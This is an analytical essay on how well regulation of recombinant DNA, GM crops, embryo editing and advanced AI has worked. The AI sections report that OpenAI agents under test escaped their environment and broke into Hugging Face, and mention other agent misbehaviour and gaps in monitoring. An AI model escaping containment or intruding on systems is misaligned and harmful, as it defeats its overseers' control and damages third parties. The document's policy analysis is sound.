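In 1974, American biologists called for a worldwide pause on certain genetic engineering experiments. Scientists at the Asilomar meeting replaced the pause with containment rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, turned those rules into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing.

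The recorded breaches are few and differ greatly in seriousness. In early 1977, University of California researchers cloned the rat insulin gene using a vector (the DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium) that the NIH had not certified. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the experiment created no hazard and that the researchers said they had destroyed the material. The researchers repeated the work with a certified vector, which was technically inferior and less safe. They announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

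In December 1977 the NIH withheld money from Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) attributes this to a missing certificate for his laboratory. The NIH restored the funding in June 1978. In *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*, Hays judged that everyone involved looked relatively innocent in retrospect.

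The most serious case was in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients abroad. The NIH found that he had broken both its guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. It penalised his existing grants and limited his chances of getting new ones for three years.

Universities had a strong reason to comply because they could lose their grants. The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* explains that the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money. It is less clear how much they constrained companies, which had no grants to lose. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies made private laboratories follow the guidelines, while Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*,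 says the guidelines did not constrain them. Compliance was probably good in universities, but the insulin case suggests that some breaches stayed hidden, at least for a while.

The rules also changed behaviour. Biologists badly wanted to do these experiments, and without the pause and the guidelines they would surely have started sooner and with less containment. One participant said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that people at Asilomar were mostly excited about the work to come.

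The change was short-lived, however. Revised guidelines eased the rules for *E. coli* from January 1979. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history written for the fiftieth anniversary, adds that the revision shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. By about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. Walters admired the committee, so he may underestimate the delay.

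### Whether there was any harm to prevent

The National Library of Medicine says that three decades of recombinant DNA research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic germ. The lack of such an accident under the strict rules doesn't show whether the rules worked or the hazard was small. The years after the rules were relaxed are much more informative, because some accidents should have happened then if strict containment had been preventing them.

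Suppose scientists did 1,000 experiments under the strict rules and a million similar ones under the relaxed rules, all without harm. By the rule of three, the million harmless experiments imply a risk of at most about three accidents per million, even with relaxed containment. The strict rules would therefore have prevented at most about 0.003 accidents in the first 1,000 experiments. This reasoning works only for the kinds of experiment that regulators relaxed. Laboratories still use heavy containment for dangerous germs, so their safety record is little evidence of what would happen without it.

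NIH scientists also tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

The hazard from most of this work therefore seems to have been very small. The rules had little or no problem to solve, so it would be a mistake to credit them with the absence of disasters. Walters accepts that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers, but argues that caution was prudent given what people knew in 1975. That seems right, particularly since the delay was short.

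Fredrickson, who administered the rules, writes that they also "paradoxically hobbled" the study of the actual risks by restricting experiments. Walters thinks the bigger fault was that the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to relax them could look like violations. An evaluator who treats stricter rules as better would score the later relaxation as a failure, although it was a sensible response to evidence.

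### Who got to make the rules

Some critics think the Asilomar meeting's main success was keeping regulation in scientists' hands. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against GM crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's observation that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends", leaving out wider ethical issues and possible abuses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a 1976 hearing at which the biologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might see researchers as having vested interests in the rules. The NIH still issued guidelines along the lines scientific experts had recommended.

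Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate genetic engineering research, and none became law. An anniversary essay in *Science*, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts, argues that self-regulation may have protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

Scheffler agrees that oversight stayed with scientists at the national level but finds that communities around Boston also regulated the work. In 1976 the city of Cambridge stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months, and a board of residents then recommended rules stricter than the NIH's. In June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers afterward. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules. Companies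 came to like having settled rules because they made it safer to invest in a laboratory.

The critics are right that Congress passed no federal law, but they may give the scientists too much credit, since Congress was itself deeply divided over whether to legislate. If the organisers aimed to avoid a federal law, they succeeded, but that result is evidence about who held power and doesn't show whether anyone was safer.

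### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000, is the main international agreement on GM crops and has 173 parties. It covers living modified organisms, such as GM seeds, that cross borders. Before the first shipment of a new kind of GM seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country, which can assess the risks and refuse the shipment. Each party must pass the laws needed to carry out the protocol.

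The parties do fairly well at paperwork. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) says that 135 parties (78%) had filed their latest national report by June 2026, and 69% had met the deadline. Every party that could name a contact for the protocol's information exchange had done so. But Papua New Guinea had missed three national reports in a row.

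They do much worse at passing laws. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) found that 55% of the parties it analysed had fully introduced the required measures, with very large differences between regions:

| Region | Parties with all measures in place |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 100% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 81% |
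| Asia and the Pacific | 63% |
| Africa | 30% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% |

Even 55% is probably too high, because only 99 of the 171 parties at the time had filed a complete report by the cut-off date, and countries that file on time are likely to be better organised than the rest. The 55% represents 51 countries, or 30% of all parties. In 2026 the compliance committee still saw "only limited progress" on this obligation, despite years of letters, action plans and offers of help.

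### Effects on trade and planting

The protocol's central procedure is seldom used. In the 2020 analysis, only 15 parties reported deciding whether to import a modified organism for release into the environment during the reporting period. Of the 11 that specified their decision, seven had approved an import with conditions, two had approved one without conditions and two had prohibited one.

The protocol also does not bind the United States, Argentina or Canada, which never joined and had more than half of the world's GM cropland in 2019. The total area grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019, so the regime did not stop the technology from spreading.

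GM crops are rare in European fields, but the protocol had little to do with that. The European Union had stopped approving new GM crops by 1999, before the protocol existed, and supermarkets were already removing GM food from their shelves. EU rules and consumer hostility limited the planting of GM crops far more than their use in animal feed, for which the EU still imports large amounts of GM soya.

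The protocol may have had more influence in poorer countries that had no biosafety law. The compliance committee says its efforts contributed to new legislation in some cases and renewed political attention in others. The committee is assessing its own work, but the claim is modest and plausible. Whether more biosafety law is an improvement depends on what the laws prevent.

### No confirmed harm, and no measure of it

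Nobody has confirmed that an approved GM crop damaged human health. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) cites an extensive review that found no support for such effects. As with recombinant DNA, this could mean that regulators kept dangerous crops off the market or that there were hardly any dangerous crops. Long experience in countries with lighter rules, such as the United States, favours the second explanation.

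The protocol's main purpose is to protect wild species and ecosystems, but there is very little evidence on whether it does. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists dozens of indicators for the current review, but none of them measures harm to nature. The indicators include the share of parties with laws, trained staff and complete reports, and the number of visits to the protocol's website.

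Governments are still adding rules. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the biodiversity meetings in Armenia in October 2026 produced a decision on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The convention's executive secretary, Astrid Schomaker, said there that the test is what governments change when they get home. The protocol's own review mostly counts what governments put in writing, so it would not show whether they had met this test.

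### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

So far, the rules on GM crops look like a harmless precaution that may have been unnecessary, unless an evaluator also counts the benefits people missed because of them.

Scientists created Golden Rice, the best-known example, by adding two genes so that the grain produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000–500,000 children a year, according to Wesseler and Zilberman, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. A prototype existed in 1999, and the developers offered the rice free of charge, but no country had approved it for growing by 2012.

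Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They start from an earlier study's estimate that India lost 2.3 million healthy years annually to early death and illness from vitamin A deficiency. Under that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would have saved about 204,000 of these a year, or 9%, which comes to 2.04 million over the ten years from 2002. The 1.4 million figure is lower because it discounts later years at a rate of 3%.

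If a healthy year is valued at only $500, the ten-year delay cost about $707 million. Introducing the rice would have cost far less, roughly $16 million for a publicity campaign and $125,000 a year for extra breeding.

They also give a larger figure, $1.7 billion. In their model, waiting made sense only if the Indian government feared hidden costs of at least this much from the rice. The figure is not the cost of the delay or an estimate of damage the rice might do. The calculation assumes an even chance that the fear would prove unfounded and an average wait of ten years to find out. If the government was not weighing costs and benefits in this way, or had no finished rice to approve, we can learn little from the figure.

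Critics mainly attacked the estimate's assumption that farmers could have begun planting in 2002, when the rice was still far from ready. Some early versions contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and the lines with up to 35 micrograms did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that local farmers wanted to grow.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that they took the date from the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers. They also blame regulation for much of the slow breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, and each approval is expensive, so breeders had to choose one insertion and cross it into every local variety instead of testing many insertions at once.

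The second point is a good one. But the hopes of a technology's developers are a poor estimate of what would have happened without the rules, much as Kennedy's warning was for nuclear weapons. The date matters a great deal, as a simple calculation at 204,000 healthy years a year shows:

| Year the rice would have been ready under lighter rules | Healthy years lost in India by 2012 |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.0 million |
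| 2007 | 1.0 million |
| 2012 or later | None |

The truth is probably closer to the middle row than the top one.

Critics also argued that there were other ways to provide vitamin A, and the Philippines did reduce vitamin A deficiency without Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and that the alternatives are expensive. They chose India partly because they expected the problem to last longer there. Even so, any progress India made with vitamin capsules or better diets would have reduced the number of children the rice could save.

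Little of this is due to the Cartagena Protocol itself. Wesseler and Zilberman mainly blame opposition within India, which worked through India's own approval system. The Philippines, also a party to the protocol, approved Golden Rice for growing in 2021, although a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

Counting the healthy years lost to delay can change whether strict national rules count as a success. Suppose the rules delayed Golden Rice by five years, India lost a million healthy years as a result, and there was a 1% chance that the rice was dangerous. The delay would have been worthwhile only if, had the rice been dangerous, it could have prevented the loss of more than 100 million healthy years, over 40 times India's annual loss from vitamin A deficiency. It is hard to imagine how two genes for beta-carotene could do that much damage. The rules that delayed Golden Rice therefore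 almost certainly did more harm than good, even if the 2002 starting date is wrong.

This one case doesn't show that rules on GM crops do more harm than good in general. Few other crops target a deadly deficiency, and delaying a soya bean that tolerates weedkiller mostly costs farmers money. An evaluator of the whole regime would need estimates for many crops, including any harmful ones that developers dropped because they expected regulators to reject them.

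### Heritable genome editing

Changes to the genes of an early embryo can pass to the resulting child's descendants. No global treaty deals specifically with such changes, but there is a widely shared norm against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, backed by many national laws. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited this use and none expressly allowed it.

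In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the work, partly because the editing could have caused dangerous mutations that later generations would inherit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China then amended its criminal law to cover such experiments explicitly. This response was far harsher than the NIH's penalties against Cline.

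Only one breach is known since the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, but that may reflect poor detection rather than excellent compliance. The world found out because a reporter noticed the trial in a public registry and He Jiankui then announced the births himself. A clinic that wanted no publicity could skip both the registration and the announcement, and an edited child need not look any different from other children. Nobody knows the chance of discovering each case, but if it were one in four, one known case would suggest about four in total, and if it were one in twenty, about 20.

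The episode also exposed a weakness in how scientists police one another. Several American researchers had heard something of He Jiankui's plans beforehand, and none of them stopped him. The severe response probably made a repeat less likely, but it may also have taught anyone tempted to try to keep quiet about it.

It is hard to say how much the norm changed behaviour before 2018. Many fertility clinics could have obtained the equipment, and almost none seem to have used it to edit embryos. But most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one, and editing was too unreliable for a responsible doctor to want to try. The norm was what Downs and colleagues, writing about treaties, call shallow, because it mostly forbade something few people would have done anyway.

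NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) explains that newer techniques, including base editing and prime editing, are more precise than the one He Jiankui used. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (June 2026) reports that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* describes the ethical debate as far from settled. Such laboratory research does not break the norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but it removes one of the practical reasons for obeying it.

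Investors have also become interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Origin's conduct is some of the best available evidence that the rules constrain companies. American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to NPR, Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. The company would not need to change the law if it thought it could ignore it. However, the law does not apply abroad, and the legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR she fears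 that patients will travel to clinics in countries with looser rules.

Whether the norm has solved its problem depends on which problem it is meant to solve. If the aim is to protect children from an unsafe procedure, it has done well so far, with three known births and no confirmed injury. If the aim is to prevent the engineering of smarter or stronger people, the norm has hardly been tested, because nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Some attendees at a June 2025 meeting on the subject in Berkeley were openly interested in trying.

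The norm could also do harm, as the delay to Golden Rice did, but only once the technology works. Most scientists still think it is too early to use edited embryos to make babies, so the norm has probably deprived very few families of anything. NPR interviewed a couple who had been through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They got one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. The couple have invested in Origin, so they are not neutral. But if editing becomes safe, an evaluator will have to count the harm to families like theirs against the norm.

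## What has been measured about rules for advanced AI

The rules for advanced AI include companies' voluntary promises and safety policies, laws in the European Union and California, and United States restrictions on exports of AI chips. Most of these rules date from 2022 or later. Because there is so little experience with them, people who propose new rules often cite older regimes as proof of what works.

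### Precedents that "worked"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an international agency like the IAEA, or controls on chips modelled on those for uranium and plutonium. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and bold ideas. Anyone who recommends copying the nuclear regime needs to know whether it succeeded, which these other uses don't require.

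The review cites one contrast between the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the "relative success" of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also cites Toby Ord's caution that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security arrangements, covering nuclear safeguards, American and Russian arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and arms exports. They described each arrangement's purpose, powers and governance, and a case of non-compliance. Their conclusion that verification is essential is a judgement about compliance. They did not estimate what states would have done without the agreements, or how much danger remains.

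Their own cases support the conclusion less well than they suggest. Informants, not inspectors, first exposed both Iran's secret nuclear work and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Only Iran's treaty had inspectors, who could then follow up, but a few examples can't show how often inspections catch or deter cheating.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide system for pausing the training of dangerous AI models by restricting access to chips. They cite four precedents, each of which they credit with a different kind of success:

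| Precedent | Main evidence of success | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | Most states complied or gave in to pressure, and inspectors detected violations | Compliance |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members destroyed virtually all declared stockpiles | Compliance, for declared weapons only |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports | Members wrote its control lists into national law | Output |
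| Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme | Vaccines arrived within a year instead of the usual 5–10 | Change from past practice |

Only the vaccine programme has a baseline for comparison, and companies would surely have hurried during a pandemic even without the programme. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the nuclear regime appears to be the most successful model for preventing nuclear misuse. But it probably changed behaviour mostly when combined with pressure from powerful countries, so an AI treaty that copied the inspections without the pressure might achieve much less.

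### Scores from public documents

Four research groups have scored AI companies on their promises or their openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether companies kept eight promises that they began making in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades companies' policies for limiting catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores what companies disclose about their models. The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, covers the widest range of practices of the four.

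| Study | What it scored | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 indicators | Companies' public documents to the end of 2024 | Average 53%, range 13–83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks, 65 criteria | The published frameworks | Median 18%, range 8–34% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 indicators | Public information and companies' own transparency reports | Average 41 out of 100, range 14–95 |
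| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Mostly public information, plus survey answers from five companies | Highest grade C+, three companies failed |

The first two studies used only public documents, and the other two relied heavily on them or on companies' own statements. A company will therefore score badly if it says little about its precautions, however good they are, and may score well for good writing even if it does little.

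Companies promised the White House that they would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this promise, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences in public. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their main text. The lower figure fits their other results, because three companies met two of the three indicators and only two others met any, which makes about 8 points out of 48.

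A high score can also mean very little. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to label AI-generated images and sound, but half of them had no models that produce either. Every company got credit for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

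Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score of 18% is not a compliance rate, because they did not check whether companies did what they had written. They concede that the standard is aspirational, but a company that combined the best parts of its competitors' frameworks would still score 54%. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

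Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. xAI published a draft with specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and in August it published a final version without those limits. Whatever the reason for the change, an evaluator who checked Grok 4 against only the final version would find no breach of them.

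Comparing scores over time is also difficult. The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the rise came from a new procedure that invited companies to submit information they had not published before. In 2025 Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable either. Some companies did become more secretive, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

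Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's extensive outside testing. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. OpenAI's procedures may still have been better than its competitors', but the score was a poor guide to whether they were good enough.

### The first legal duties

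*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) describes how people who share AI models on the platform Hugging Face referred to the EU's AI Act about a month after the Act's transparency duties took effect. Of 1,394 model descriptions that mentioned the Act, 1,128 (81%) did so in short statements, mostly about who was responsible for complying rather than how they complied. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the study covered only English text and a publisher can comply without naming the Act.

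California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how they follow it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The case should not yet count as a breach, because it is still an accusation and not a finding.

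A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. Competition may explain these changes better than the law does, but whatever the cause, the companies can now comply with the law more easily.

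*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the EU's rules on disclosing training data with those in AB 2013, a California law. Companies that break the AI Act's transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The California law has no clear path to enforcement, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Many of the same companies must comply with both, so researchers could study the effect of enforcement by comparing what they disclose under each, much as Mitchell compared two sets of rules for the same tankers.

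Outside assessors can check things that are not in any public document. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each agreement has a set scope and lets OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

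In an earlier METR exercise, two researchers with this kind of access spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found that when they began, the company was not monitoring one important kind of training at all. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to that training for its most capable models. Either the assessment or the July break-in could have led to the change.

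### What companies did differently

Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the White House promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. The researchers suspect a selection effect, in which the promises already fitted the first group's business practices better. The same problem affects Wan and colleagues' finding that signatories of the EU's voluntary code for AI models were slightly more transparent than other companies.

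The timing of the safety frameworks is better evidence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that have done so and six that have not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before Seoul, so the promise can't have prompted those first versions. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

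Publishing a framework matters only if it affects later decisions. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require a specific response when a model reaches a stated capability level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced early warnings, or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic, one of these developers, applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May, as its policy required. This is reasonable evidence that a written rule shaped a decision, although a cautious company might have added the safeguards anyway.

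Researchers have tried a more formal comparison for election rules, though these don't address the safety of advanced models. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found no overall link between state laws on AI-generated content and how much of it candidates used. Federal candidates in states with such laws used slightly less, but state and municipal candidates showed no detectable difference. Testing three groups separately gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so the federal result could easily be luck. The researchers say it does not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

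### Chip export controls

The effect of American export controls on AI chips is easier to study, because only a few companies make advanced chips and researchers can estimate how many there are. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers that stayed just within the limits, and another after the government tightened the rules in 2023. The controls changed Nvidia's behavior, since it had no other reason to weaken its products.

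Their effect on China's total computing capacity is much less certain. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of large AI computing sites, in which the United States had about 75% of the capacity and China 15%. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and owners often keep such sites secret. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, in Tennessee, but this comparison doesn't measure either country's total capacity.

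Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Even an exact figure for the gap would not show how much of it the controls caused. If American capacity is 100, the 2025 dataset puts China at 20. The share of the gap due to the controls then depends on what China would have had without them:

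| Chinese capacity without the controls | Share of the gap due to the controls |
|---|---|
| 25 | 6% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 80 | 75% |

The lower estimates are plausible because American companies spend far more on data centres. But Chinese companies may spend less partly because they can't buy the best chips. Huawei's low output is also tied to the controls, since the United States and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. An evaluator who treats spending and output as unrelated to the controls will underestimate the controls' effect.

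The Chinese government is responsible for some of the gap. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that the United States had just allowed back on sale.

Businesspeople disagree about the controls on advanced chips, and most have a stake in them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 because they had spurred Chinese competitors. Both could be right if the controls limit China's capacity now but help its chip industry grow later.

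The controls probably explain a substantial part of the gap, since Chinese companies went to great trouble to get the restricted chips. The gap is an outcome, but the controls' purpose is to limit what China can do with AI, especially for its military. Chinese developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by training more efficiently or by training on the outputs of stronger models.

### Counting incidents

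In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to a letter from several state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the intrusion lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions. METR found that about 700 agents took part. A database could therefore record one incident, about 700 or more than 17,000, depending on whether it counts intrusions, agents or actions.

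California's SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Other reportable incidents include deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that a break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule, and that OpenAI has asked California to extend its law to models still in training. If the state's annual summaries, due from January 2027, show few or no incidents, that may only reflect these narrow definitions.

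When the number of reported incidents rises, an evaluator has to separate several possible causes:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share that someone detects and discloses

In this invented example, reports triple in every row after the first:

| | Agent tasks (millions) | Incidents per million tasks | Share disclosed | Actual incidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
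| Starting year | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| More use | 30 | 10 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| More dangerous agents | 10 | 30 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Better reporting | 10 | 10 | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Safer agents, more use, better reporting | 20 | 5 | 30% | 100 | 30 |

In the last row, agents have become twice as safe, but a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had tripled. The increase in use also matters, because harm to the public depends on the total number of incidents rather than the rate.

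Disclosure has changed. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. An evaluator who counted cases by publication date would see a surge in the autumn, although most of them happened before the July break-in. Other companies may have had as many cases and published fewer.

The break-in is strong evidence that the existing rules and company safeguards did not prevent a serious failure. It does not show whether such failures are becoming more or less common for a given amount of use, or how many more there would have been without the rules.

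### Records to start keeping now

Evaluators in 2030 will be able to read today's laws and published frameworks if someone keeps dated copies, but other information will disappear unless someone records it now.

The most urgent figures are those needed to interpret incident counts. Companies would have to record how many tasks their agents perform and what systems the agents can reach, using the same definitions each year. They would also need to estimate what share of misbehaviour they detect, for example by staging incidents and checking whether their monitoring systems detect them. Nobody can run that test on a monitoring system the company has already replaced.

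Companies also retire old models. If they keep working copies, researchers can run the same tests on models from before and after a new rule. Otherwise, researchers will have to rely on old scores from tests that have since changed.

To judge whether a future law changes companies' behaviour, researchers need to know what the companies were doing before they expected the law. Useful figures include how long companies test a model before release, how many people work on safety and how often a safety team delays a launch. Companies could give these figures to a trusted outsider in confidence. Researchers should also collect them from smaller developers that the law will not cover, as a comparison group.

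Governments could record how many chips each country has and which chip orders they refuse. Refused orders are some of the best evidence of what buyers would have done without the controls, but they understate demand because many buyers never apply.

Before a rule takes effect, experts could also record what they expect companies to do with and without it. Evaluators could read these forecasts years later without the risk of hindsight bias, which may have influenced the estimates for acid rain.
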